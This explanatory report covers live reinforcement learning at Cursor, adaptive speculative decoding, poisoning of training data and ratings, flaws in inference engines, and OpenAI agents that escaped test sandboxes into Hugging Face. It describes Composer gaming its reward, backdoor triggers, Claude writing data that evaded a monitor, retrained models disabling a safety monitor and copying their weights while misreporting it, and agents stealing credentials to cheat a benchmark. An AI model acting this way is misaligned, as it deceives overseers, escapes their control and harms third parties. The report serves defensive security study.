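Coding models mostly learn from simulated tasks. A container can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who may give vague instructions or change the goal halfway through. Jackson and colleagues avoid this problem at Cursor by training the Composer model on its interactions with real users, a method they call real-time reinforcement learning. Training on real use also matters because a model that can distinguish training from real use may behave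 differently in each.

One cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's app records how users respond to the current checkpoint, for example whether they keep an edit.
2. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training server uses the rewards to update all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through Cursor's tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
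5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which limits how stale the data gets. All or nearly all of it comes from the checkpoint that the training server is about to update.

The rewards are noisy. A user may undo a good edit because the plan changed, or keep a bad one without reading it. Large batches reduce the effect of this random noise. If users keep 80% of edits, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 edits, but only 0.04 in a sample of a million. More data does not reduce a systematic error, such as users' tendency to keep code that looks right but isn't.

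Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test on users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements in quality and a larger one in speed. Cursor does not give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller figures are.

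The first measure, the share of edits that users keep, can also rise when the model becomes less useful. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on 80 easy tasks and 50% on 20 risky ones, which makes 82 kept edits out of 100. If the model stops editing on the risky tasks, users keep 72 edits out of 80, so the rate rises to 90% even though users get ten fewer useful edits. There is no evidence that this produced Cursor's result, and the drop in dissatisfied messages suggests a real improvement. But Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

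### How Composer exploited its rewards

Composer learned to issue broken commands because Cursor's pipeline discarded the examples that contained them. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, so training never penalized broken commands. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and issues a broken command 5% of the time. Most proper attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, the share of broken commands can grow even though they were never rewarded. Counting broken commands as failures removed this advantage.

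In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and code it didn't write could not earn a bad score. This was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable.

Suppose a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 30% chance of acceptance, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so asking a question scores better. A good programmer would also ask when the instructions are unclear. But Cursor's reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, and the rate then stabilised. It has not published the new formula.

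### Whether real users make exploitation harder

Jackson and colleagues think live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, since every part of the data pipeline can contain a fault. They also argue that such exploits are harder to sustain than in a simulation. A model that cheats on a simulated test gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't getting done, which helps developers find the fault.

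Cursor's own cases only partly support this. Users who received broken commands or unnecessary questions presumably disliked them, but their reactions did not correct the model. In one case the pipeline threw away the relevant examples, and in the other the reward did not penalise missing edits. Both exploits ended only when staff changed the data or the reward.

The argument also depends on the large assumption that the reward truly captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward then means a better model, which is true almost by definition, but reward exploitation happens when this assumption is false.

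Users can also be wrong. They usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but a security flaw in the code may take months to appear. In ordinary chat, people may reward flattery, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. An exploit that pleases users can last longer with live feedback than in a simulation that checks the facts.

A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same faulty reward, one on live users and one on simulated tasks, and measure how long each exploit lasted under equal monitoring. Cursor reports no such comparison. Its experience supports the more limited conclusion that live use gives engineers more evidence of an exploit if they track measures outside the reward, as Cursor did with the share of responses with edits.

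As coding models work alone for hours, users will give feedback less often, but they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should make some shortcuts easier to notice, though each reward will cover many more decisions. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, and each version would have fewer users to learn from.

### Aurora: a helper model that learns from live traffic

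A company can also use live traffic to make a model faster without changing its answers. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. Suppose the draft model continues a sentence about Paris with "lies on the Thames". The main model accepts "lies on the" and replaces "Thames" with "Seine", so one pass of the main model produces four tokens instead of one.

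The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a guess. If each guess has the same independent chance α of acceptance and the helper proposes γ tokens at a time, this formula gives the approximate speedup:

speedup ≈ (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc))

Here c is the helper's time per token divided by the main model's time per pass. With four guesses and c = 0.05, an acceptance rate of 60% makes the service about 1.9 times as fast. At 10%, it runs at 0.93 times its normal speed, because most of the time spent on guesses is wasted.

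Companies usually train the helper in advance, but it becomes less accurate when users' requests or the main model change. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurora, a system that keeps training the helper while the service runs. The serving system sends the helper's accepted and rejected guesses to a buffer, along with some of the main model's internal results. A separate server trains the helper on this data and periodically sends back new weights, which the serving system loads without stopping. Aurora does not change the main model's weights.

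The researchers tested Aurora by replaying 40,000 stored prompts on maths, databases, programming, finance and general subjects as if they were live requests. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the helper started with random weights. With the subjects mixed, Aurora's helper reached an average of 3.08 accepted tokens per check, compared with 2.63 for a fixed helper trained in advance. With the prompts grouped by subject, so that the traffic changed abruptly, it reached 2.46 after about 10,000 requests, slightly below the fixed helper's 2.57.

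Larger models gained most when the server handled few requests at once:

| Model | Requests at once | Speed compared with no helper |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1, 229 billion weights | 1 | 1.57 times |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 32 | 1.25 times |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80 billion weights | 1 | 1.51 times |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 16 | 1.09 times |

With 32 requests at once, the helper made Qwen3-Coder-Next slightly slower. Each model ran on four GPUs, and training the helper used a fifth GPU, so while training continues, the speed gain per GPU is smaller than the gain shown in the table.

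The helper adapted better after a change in traffic when it was updated often, but each update briefly interfered with serving. Wang and colleagues tried updating it at intervals from 48 to 1,600 requests. Fairly frequent updates gave the best balance, although they report the best interval as 80 requests in one place and 48 in another. Learning from rejected guesses added little when the helper proposed five tokens at a time, and more when it proposed ten.

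A badly trained helper mainly slows the answer, because the main model rejects more of its guesses but still determines the words the user sees. No second model checks Composer's output in this way, so an error in its weights can change the code a user receives. This is why Aurora can reasonably replace its helper after a few dozen requests, while Cursor runs a set of tests before each release.

The protection depends on the checking software working correctly. It covers only the answers, so someone who sends misleading traffic could still slow the service for others. Aurora's buffer also holds material from users' conversations, so it needs the same consent rules and access controls as any other training data.

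## How planted data and ratings can corrupt the next model

Developers can train the next model on users' conversations and ratings, and on text that strangers post on public web pages. In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples or ratings in this data to make the trained model misbehave. Some poisoning affects every user, for instance by teaching the model a false claim. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a trigger, such as a particular name or phrase, appears in the input, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

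### Where an attacker can contribute

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What lies between the attacker and the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | A way to post on web pages | Crawling, text extraction, quality filters, removal of duplicates |
| Purchased or shared datasets | A job at a supplier, or a dataset that others download | The buyer's own checks and screening |
| Fine-tuning files | A customer account, or access to a customer's files | The provider's screening |
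| Conversations | A user account | Training settings, removal of spam and personal details, selection |
| Ratings | A user account | Any checks on raters, and the ratings of other users |

These routes give the attacker different amounts of control. Someone who supplies a dataset can write both the questions and the answers. A chatbot user writes only the questions, and their ratings can only make the model's own answers more or less likely.

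Contractors often supply the examples for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Apart from poisoning, a shared dataset can contain code that runs when someone loads it, which gives attackers a way to break in.

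A fine-tuning file from a customer normally changes only that customer's version of the model. Some providers let customers supply the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and a customer could use it to reward harmful answers. *Bait* (2026) describes a defence in which the provider mixes openly harmful answers into those the program scores. If the program gives these a higher score, the provider penalises learning from its scores.

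### From a web comment to a training set

Most text that someone plants on the web never gets as far as a training server. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for public comments. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and replaced real comments in the saved copies with short planted questions and answers. They then applied the filters that the developers of an open model had used:

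| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, and most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The real number could be higher, since the experiment did not include websites' moderators and spam filters.

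Some kinds of planted text are much less effective. Advertisements failed completely because the plain text that crawlers collect does not include them. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed strings of nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The finished models' output showed the same preference. Fine-tuning on clean conversations weakened it, more so in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

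### Why the number of documents matters more than the share

Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a training set. They would make up 0.025% of a set of one million documents but only 0.000025% of a set of one billion. If the effect depended on the share of poisoned documents, the attacker would need 250,000 of them to have the same effect on the larger set. If it depends on the number, 250 are still enough, and the larger set offers more places to plant them.

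Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters most. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

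For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

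If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, filters have to catch nearly all of them. A filter must remove 90% of 1,000 planted documents, or 99.9% of 100,000, to leave only 100, the number with which the attack failed in this experiment.

It is not clear from the main experiment how dangerous the attack would be in practice. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour of limited use to an attacker, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

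### A backdoor that survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor and followed it through every stage of training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This later training included imitation of good examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning.

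The backdoor made the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. In the other, it was an ordinary-looking file path that a user's own request might contain. The table shows the share of test tasks on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts:

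| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it produces high numbers. An agent with a 7% chance of producing the command on each attempt would score 90% (1 − 0.93³²).

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ability tests. The results above came from planted documents that stated the rule as a fact. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model.

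With the rare string and 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of tasks, so this experiment does not show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor of this kind. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the text.

They also found that the backdoor became stronger as models grew, while Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference in larger models. The results may differ because the planted behaviours differ. Clean conversations could weaken a general preference between companies but have little effect on a rule whose trigger never appears in them. Neither team tested models larger than 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

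### False facts and insecure code through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can add false information to a model by prompting it and rating its answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. If the company trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to repeat the false statement, even when other users ask about the subject normally.

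The experiments used two open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the main results come from one, Zephyr-7B-beta. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. Before training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% to 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

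Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. For false financial news, the model chose the wrong answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time, even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000. Insecure code was much easier to introduce. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off an important security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

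The training method also matters. The main results come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the false answer appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. These figures are far lower than the main results, although the researchers call the two methods' results comparable.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites older work by Rando and Tramèr, who tried to create a trigger phrase that makes a model obey any harmful request. The attack failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data, which would be 50,000 comparisons in a set of a million. Planting one false claim may need only hundreds of ratings, while removing a model's safety training may need a large share of all of them. *LLM Hypnosis* also didn't test any commercial services, which may have protections that outsiders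 can't examine.

### Harmful data that passes the screen

Many companies screen training data for harmful content. Standard filters can often stop openly malicious examples, according to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), so a capable attacker would write data that looks harmless.

Anthropic tested this with its own model, Claude, as the attacker. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor as often as it liked. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

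According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each dataset had up to 5,000 examples, and the monitor rejected it if more than 10% of them, or more than 100 in total, looked suspicious. For a full set of 5,000, the limit of 100 is stricter because it is only 2% of the examples. Claude produced thousands of datasets over several runs.

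One successful dataset described a school of natural beekeeping in which the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. After training on it, a model refused to turn on a safety monitor. Another dataset contained monologues by people in ordinary jobs who secretly control small details of their work. In a test, the model trained on it copied its own weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, says the retrained models included an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

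The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker would probably not have unlimited access to the monitor, and would have to make the data resemble what the company normally trains on. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of its defences. The next planned experiment is more realistic, because Claude's data will make up only a small part of the training set.

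Still, the result exposes a weakness in checking examples one at a time. Each answer in these datasets was a reasonable reply to its question, and the harmful pattern existed only across thousands of them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in artificial records of AI agents. Training on the records still caused misalignment after the harmful actions were removed.

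### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German.

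The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

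The clean data probably helps the model find the trigger, which is the name Michael. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears with the number task, so training can attribute the German habit to the task instead. The habit then never shows in ordinary chats, because they do not contain the task. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the best explanation for the habit.

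Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when a chat contains the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

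With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they match closely (q = 1), but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (q = 0). The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict the strength of a real backdoor.

They saw the same pattern with more worrying behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Developers sometimes add such instructions to stop the cheating from spreading to other situations. When the training data consisted entirely of these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under a normal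 instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

Clean data does not always help the attacker. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate to zero, and the attack needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, however much clean data there was. The language experiments used small models, with data the researchers had constructed, and almost all trained only adapters. The finding still matters for data checks, because a company that tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could see nothing wrong. Removing names, templates and other marks of a dataset's source before mixing it with others might help, though the researchers have not tested this.

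### How well the defences work

Of these experiments, only Anthropic's let the attacker practise against a defence, and the attacker defeated it. The evidence for the other common defences is weaker or absent.

*LLM Hypnosis* did not test limits on raters, an obvious defense against the attack it describes. If each account could submit only ten ratings a day, 200 bad ratings would take one account 20 days, or 20 accounts one day. A reputation system could give less weight to new accounts and to people who often disagree with trusted reviewers, but a patient attacker could earn a good reputation first. It might be more effective to ignore ratings when the user's own message contained the text of the answer, since the attack depends on such messages.

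Researchers are also developing training methods that tolerate some false ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the effect of false preferences as less direct and harder to predict than that of false numerical rewards, which also makes attacks more difficult.

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicates did not affect whether planted comments survived, probably because each comment was a small part of a different page. Removing duplicates should work better against an attacker who posts the same page many times. But an attacker with a language model has little reason to do that, because the model can write every document differently, as in the work by Hu and colleagues.

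Some researchers want to screen training examples by how they would change the model's weights, rather than by their text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the gradient each example would produce, because examples with very different wording can push the model in the same direction. This could catch some data that looks harmless to a reader. But Clarke and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because an example's effect can depend on what else is in the training set.

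A company could hold back recent data for a week or a month to give moderators time to remove planted pages and ban fake accounts. The experiments above did not test this. The delay would help only if someone noticed the attack before it ended. It also fits badly with learning from live use, because at Cursor's fastest rate of one checkpoint every five hours, data held for a week would come from a model about 34 versions old.

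Comparing a new checkpoint with an old one can reveal unintended changes, but gradual changes can go unnoticed if the old checkpoint is always the previous one. Suppose poisoned data raises the share of harmful requests a model obeys by 0.5 percentage points with each update, and an alarm goes off at a 2-point increase. The alarm would go off by the fourth update if each version were compared with the original, but never if each were compared only with the one before. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) uses a fixed reference, measuring changes against the released model's responses to harmful requests before fine-tuning.

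The comparison still misses a backdoor if the tests don't include the trigger. Searching for an unknown trigger is hard. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ different sequences of three tokens, and trying a thousand a second would take about 250,000 years. A search can be easier if similar triggers also work. In the file-path experiment, paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that had. Clarke and colleagues' cheating model also gave more misaligned answers under an instruction that only resembled the original one. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly ignored similar phrases, so testing those phrases would usually not have revealed them.

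Clean training data is hard to guarantee, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. A company can run the agent in a restricted environment and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls work whatever triggers the harmful behavior, but they can't stop a model from giving a user false information.

### Whether short update cycles help attackers or defenders

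No experiment described here compared short update cycles with long ones. The researchers trained models on poisoned data and measured the result, but did not repeat the cycle of release, feedback and retraining that a live service goes through. Any conclusion about how the length of the cycle matters therefore has to rest mostly on inference.

Frequent model updates help attackers by showing them results sooner. With a new checkpoint every five hours, an attacker could see within a day whether planted ratings had any effect, and change the approach if they had none. A release every three months would allow only four tries a year. Anthropic's experiment is some indirect evidence that repeated attempts matter, because Claude succeeded only after many of them. But Claude could see the monitor's verdicts and controlled the whole dataset. An outside attacker would have to judge the effect of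 a few hundred ratings from the behaviour of a model that many other people were also influencing.

A short update cycle lets defenders repair a model faster. This helps most when the damage is easy to see, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. It helps less against a backdoor, which may cause no complaints until someone uses the trigger.

Frequent updates can also complicate rolling back. Suppose poisoned ratings enter training at version 100 and the company discovers them a week later, at version 134. Every version from 100 onward would be affected, so the company would have to retrain from the version 99 checkpoint, as with a deleted chat. A company that updates its model every three months might discover the same ratings before training on them.

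Short update cycles probably favour defenders when the damage is visible and attackers when it is hidden. A company that updates its model every few hours can reduce attackers' advantage when damage is hidden by keeping old checkpoints and a record of which data went into each one. It needs that record to identify the last clean version.

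## How intruders get in through update interfaces, data loaders and test environments

An attacker who breaks into the machines can copy or replace the model immediately, while one who plants ratings or web pages has to wait for the next training run and hope the filters don't remove the data. The interface that receives new weights, the software that opens datasets, and the containers in which a model runs code are all designed to accept data or code from other machines, so each gives intruders a possible way in.

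### Update interfaces that strangers can reach

A rollout server accepts commands to pause, load new weights and resume so that its model can be updated. The weight values alone don't identify who sent them. If outsiders can reach the interface, they can stop the service or replace the model, and the inference engine will keep generating responses with whatever weights are loaded.

Operators often protect an engine with an API key, a secret string that other software must include in its requests. The developers' guide, vLLM's *Security*, warns that this key covers only some of the engine's functions:

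| Command | Does the API key protect it? | What a stranger could do without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a chat message | Yes | Nothing |
| Load a LoRA adapter | Yes, and it is off by default | Nothing |
| Answer through the SageMaker-compatible interface | No | Use the model for free |
| Pause generation or cancel requests | No | Stop the service |
| Update the model's weights | No | Change the model |

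An operator could therefore require a key to load a small adapter but none to replace the whole model. Requiring the same key for every command would also be a poor solution, because ordinary client programs hold that key. The training server needs a separate credential for updates.

vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, which can pause the engine and start weight updates. It has no authentication or encryption.

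When a model is too large for one machine, vLLM splits it across several, which exchange data through PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch sends this data unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checking who is connecting. Its developers left out authorisation for speed and expect operators to use a private network. Even on a single machine, one of the PyTorch services can listen on every network interface by default.

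vLLM's developers recommend an isolated network, a firewall, and a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the engine and forwards requests to it. The proxy should work from an allow-list, which names the permitted requests and blocks all others. A list of forbidden requests would be weaker because a new version or a plugin could add a command that nobody has put on the list.

### Model files that can run code

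A bad update can also give an attacker control of the machine, depending on the file format. Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that can store almost any Python object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include function calls. To restore a date, for example, the file calls Python's date function with a year, a month and a day. A malicious file can call a function that runs a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, so checking the finished object can't prevent it.

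One defence is to restrict which functions a pickle file may call. A denylist has to include every dangerous function in every installed package, and an attacker can use any that it misses. An allow-list instead permits only the few functions needed to rebuild a set of weights. PyTorch's restricted loading mode uses an allow-list, but a program can turn this mode off.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because it stores no instructions and has no way to specify a function call. A file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each matrix's name, number format, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is plain numbers. A bf16 matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, takes up 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can check that the listed positions match the shape and then copy the numbers into memory.

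This protects the machine but not the model, because a safetensors file can hold correctly formatted weights from an attacker. A model's folder may also contain Python code or older pickle files alongside it. vLLM also loads its own cache files without checking that they are genuine, and some of their formats can run code, so anyone who can write to the cache may be able to take over the server.

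### The SGLang flaws of July 2026

The inference engine SGLang had several of these weaknesses at once. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published two notices about it in July 2026.

The earlier notice, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), concerned an optional backup function for mixture-of-experts models. The function opened a network connection without authentication and loaded any pickle data that arrived. Two weeks later, CERT/CC described six more flaws:

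| Function | Condition for the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an adapter sent over the network | None stated | Run code |
| Loading weights from a Hugging Face repository | None stated | Run code |
| An optional tool for recording internal data | The tool is on | Run code |
| Fetching an image for a prompt | None stated | Read local files and reach internal services |
| Showing server information | Only the administrator's key is set | Read API keys |
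| Broadcasting weights | No API keys are set | Copy all the model's weights |

The adapter function used a denylist to try to make pickle safe, but the researcher who reported the flaw bypassed the list. The weight-loading function could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted mode.

The broadcast flaw shows that an update interface can leak weights as well as receive them. A stranger could tell the server to set up a broadcast group and then send its weights to the group. A company could protect its training cluster and stored checkpoints well and still have its model stolen through a serving machine that doesn't require a key.

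CERT/CC had no patch to recommend, and its attempts to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers had failed. It advised operators to keep the interface away from untrusted networks, disable unused functions and turn off pickle for messages between SGLang's own processes. The maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, a format that stores data without instructions, but pickle was still on by default.

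The evidence on later repairs is incomplete. MITRE, which runs the public register of software flaws, lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected by the broadcast flaw. Wiz, a security company, recommends a later version that includes the patch, and SGLang has since reached version 0.5.23. Newer versions may not fix all seven flaws, so an operator should check each one before relying on an upgrade. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* lists an older flaw of this kind in another weight-update function, which SGLang fixed in version 0.5.4, according to GitLab.

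### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

The SGLang notices describe flaws that attackers could use, and attackers have already used a similar weakness in Ray on a large scale. Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work over many machines, and many companies use it for training and serving. Its developer, Anyscale, designed it for private networks. By default, anyone who could reach a cluster's job interface could submit a program for Ray to run.

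Oligo Security (2024) reported in *ShadowRay* that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and found passwords for production databases, along with access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe. Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a flaw, because its instructions told operators to keep Ray off the open internet. This left each cluster's security to whoever set up its network. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign that used hijacked clusters to attack others, and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

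vLLM can use Ray to run one model on several machines, and its developers treat everyone with access to the cluster as equally trusted. When it starts, vLLM copies nearly all the main process's environment variables to the other machines. These are settings that programs read at startup, and they often include passwords and tokens. An intruder on one GPU machine could therefore find the key to a company's cloud storage there, even if the operator had given that key only to the main server.

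vLLM's developers recommend an isolated network, Ray's own certificate checks on who may join the cluster, and a list of secrets that vLLM must not copy. Ray has also added an optional access token.

### How a dataset opened the way into Hugging Face

Companies download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could alter files there might affect many pipelines at once. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

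OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, the model receives a program with a security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that the models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, with no direct internet access.

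The sandboxes could still reach JFrog's Artifactory, a program that downloads software packages and passes them on. From 8 July, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make it send other internet requests for them. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks and began looking for a way in.

The fuller account that OpenAI published in August describes how the intrusion developed:

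1. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset. It posted them where other agents could read them.
2. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets automatically to show visitors the first few rows. This dataset used a feature of the HDF5 file format that lets one file refer to data in another, and the reference pointed to a file on the server itself. The preview returned some of the server's passwords and tokens.
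3. Later that day, another dataset included a configuration file with a template, text that software fills in automatically. The server ran code hidden in the template.
4. The agents installed a small control program, which collected new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there.
5. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters.

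The first dataset was uploaded at 04:35 UTC. The preview revealed the server's secrets three minutes later, and by 05:04 an agent had shared them with the other agents.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Yet the intrusion could not have improved most agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the right flag through an easier form of cheating. They had read the public version of the test and concluded that they also needed to use the intended method, but OpenAI's version didn't check whether they had used it.

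### What the agents reached and what stayed intact

Hugging Face's first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Together with the later reports, it gives this picture:

| Part of Hugging Face | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | Agents ran code on 41 of them |
| Internal clusters | Agents gained administrator-level access |
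| Credentials | Agents took some for cloud accounts, the private network, code and staff messaging |
| Private source code | Agents downloaded four repositories and proposed a change to one, which nobody merged |
| Customers' content | Agents read five datasets that seemed related to the tests |
| Main production database | Network restrictions blocked the agents |
| Public models, datasets and apps | No evidence of tampering |
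| Published packages and container images | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean |

OpenAI first said its models had taken the solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later found that the models had reached only a smaller internal database containing the five datasets. The finding about public datasets probably means only that the agents left other people's published work alone, because they used some public datasets to pass commands and store stolen files.

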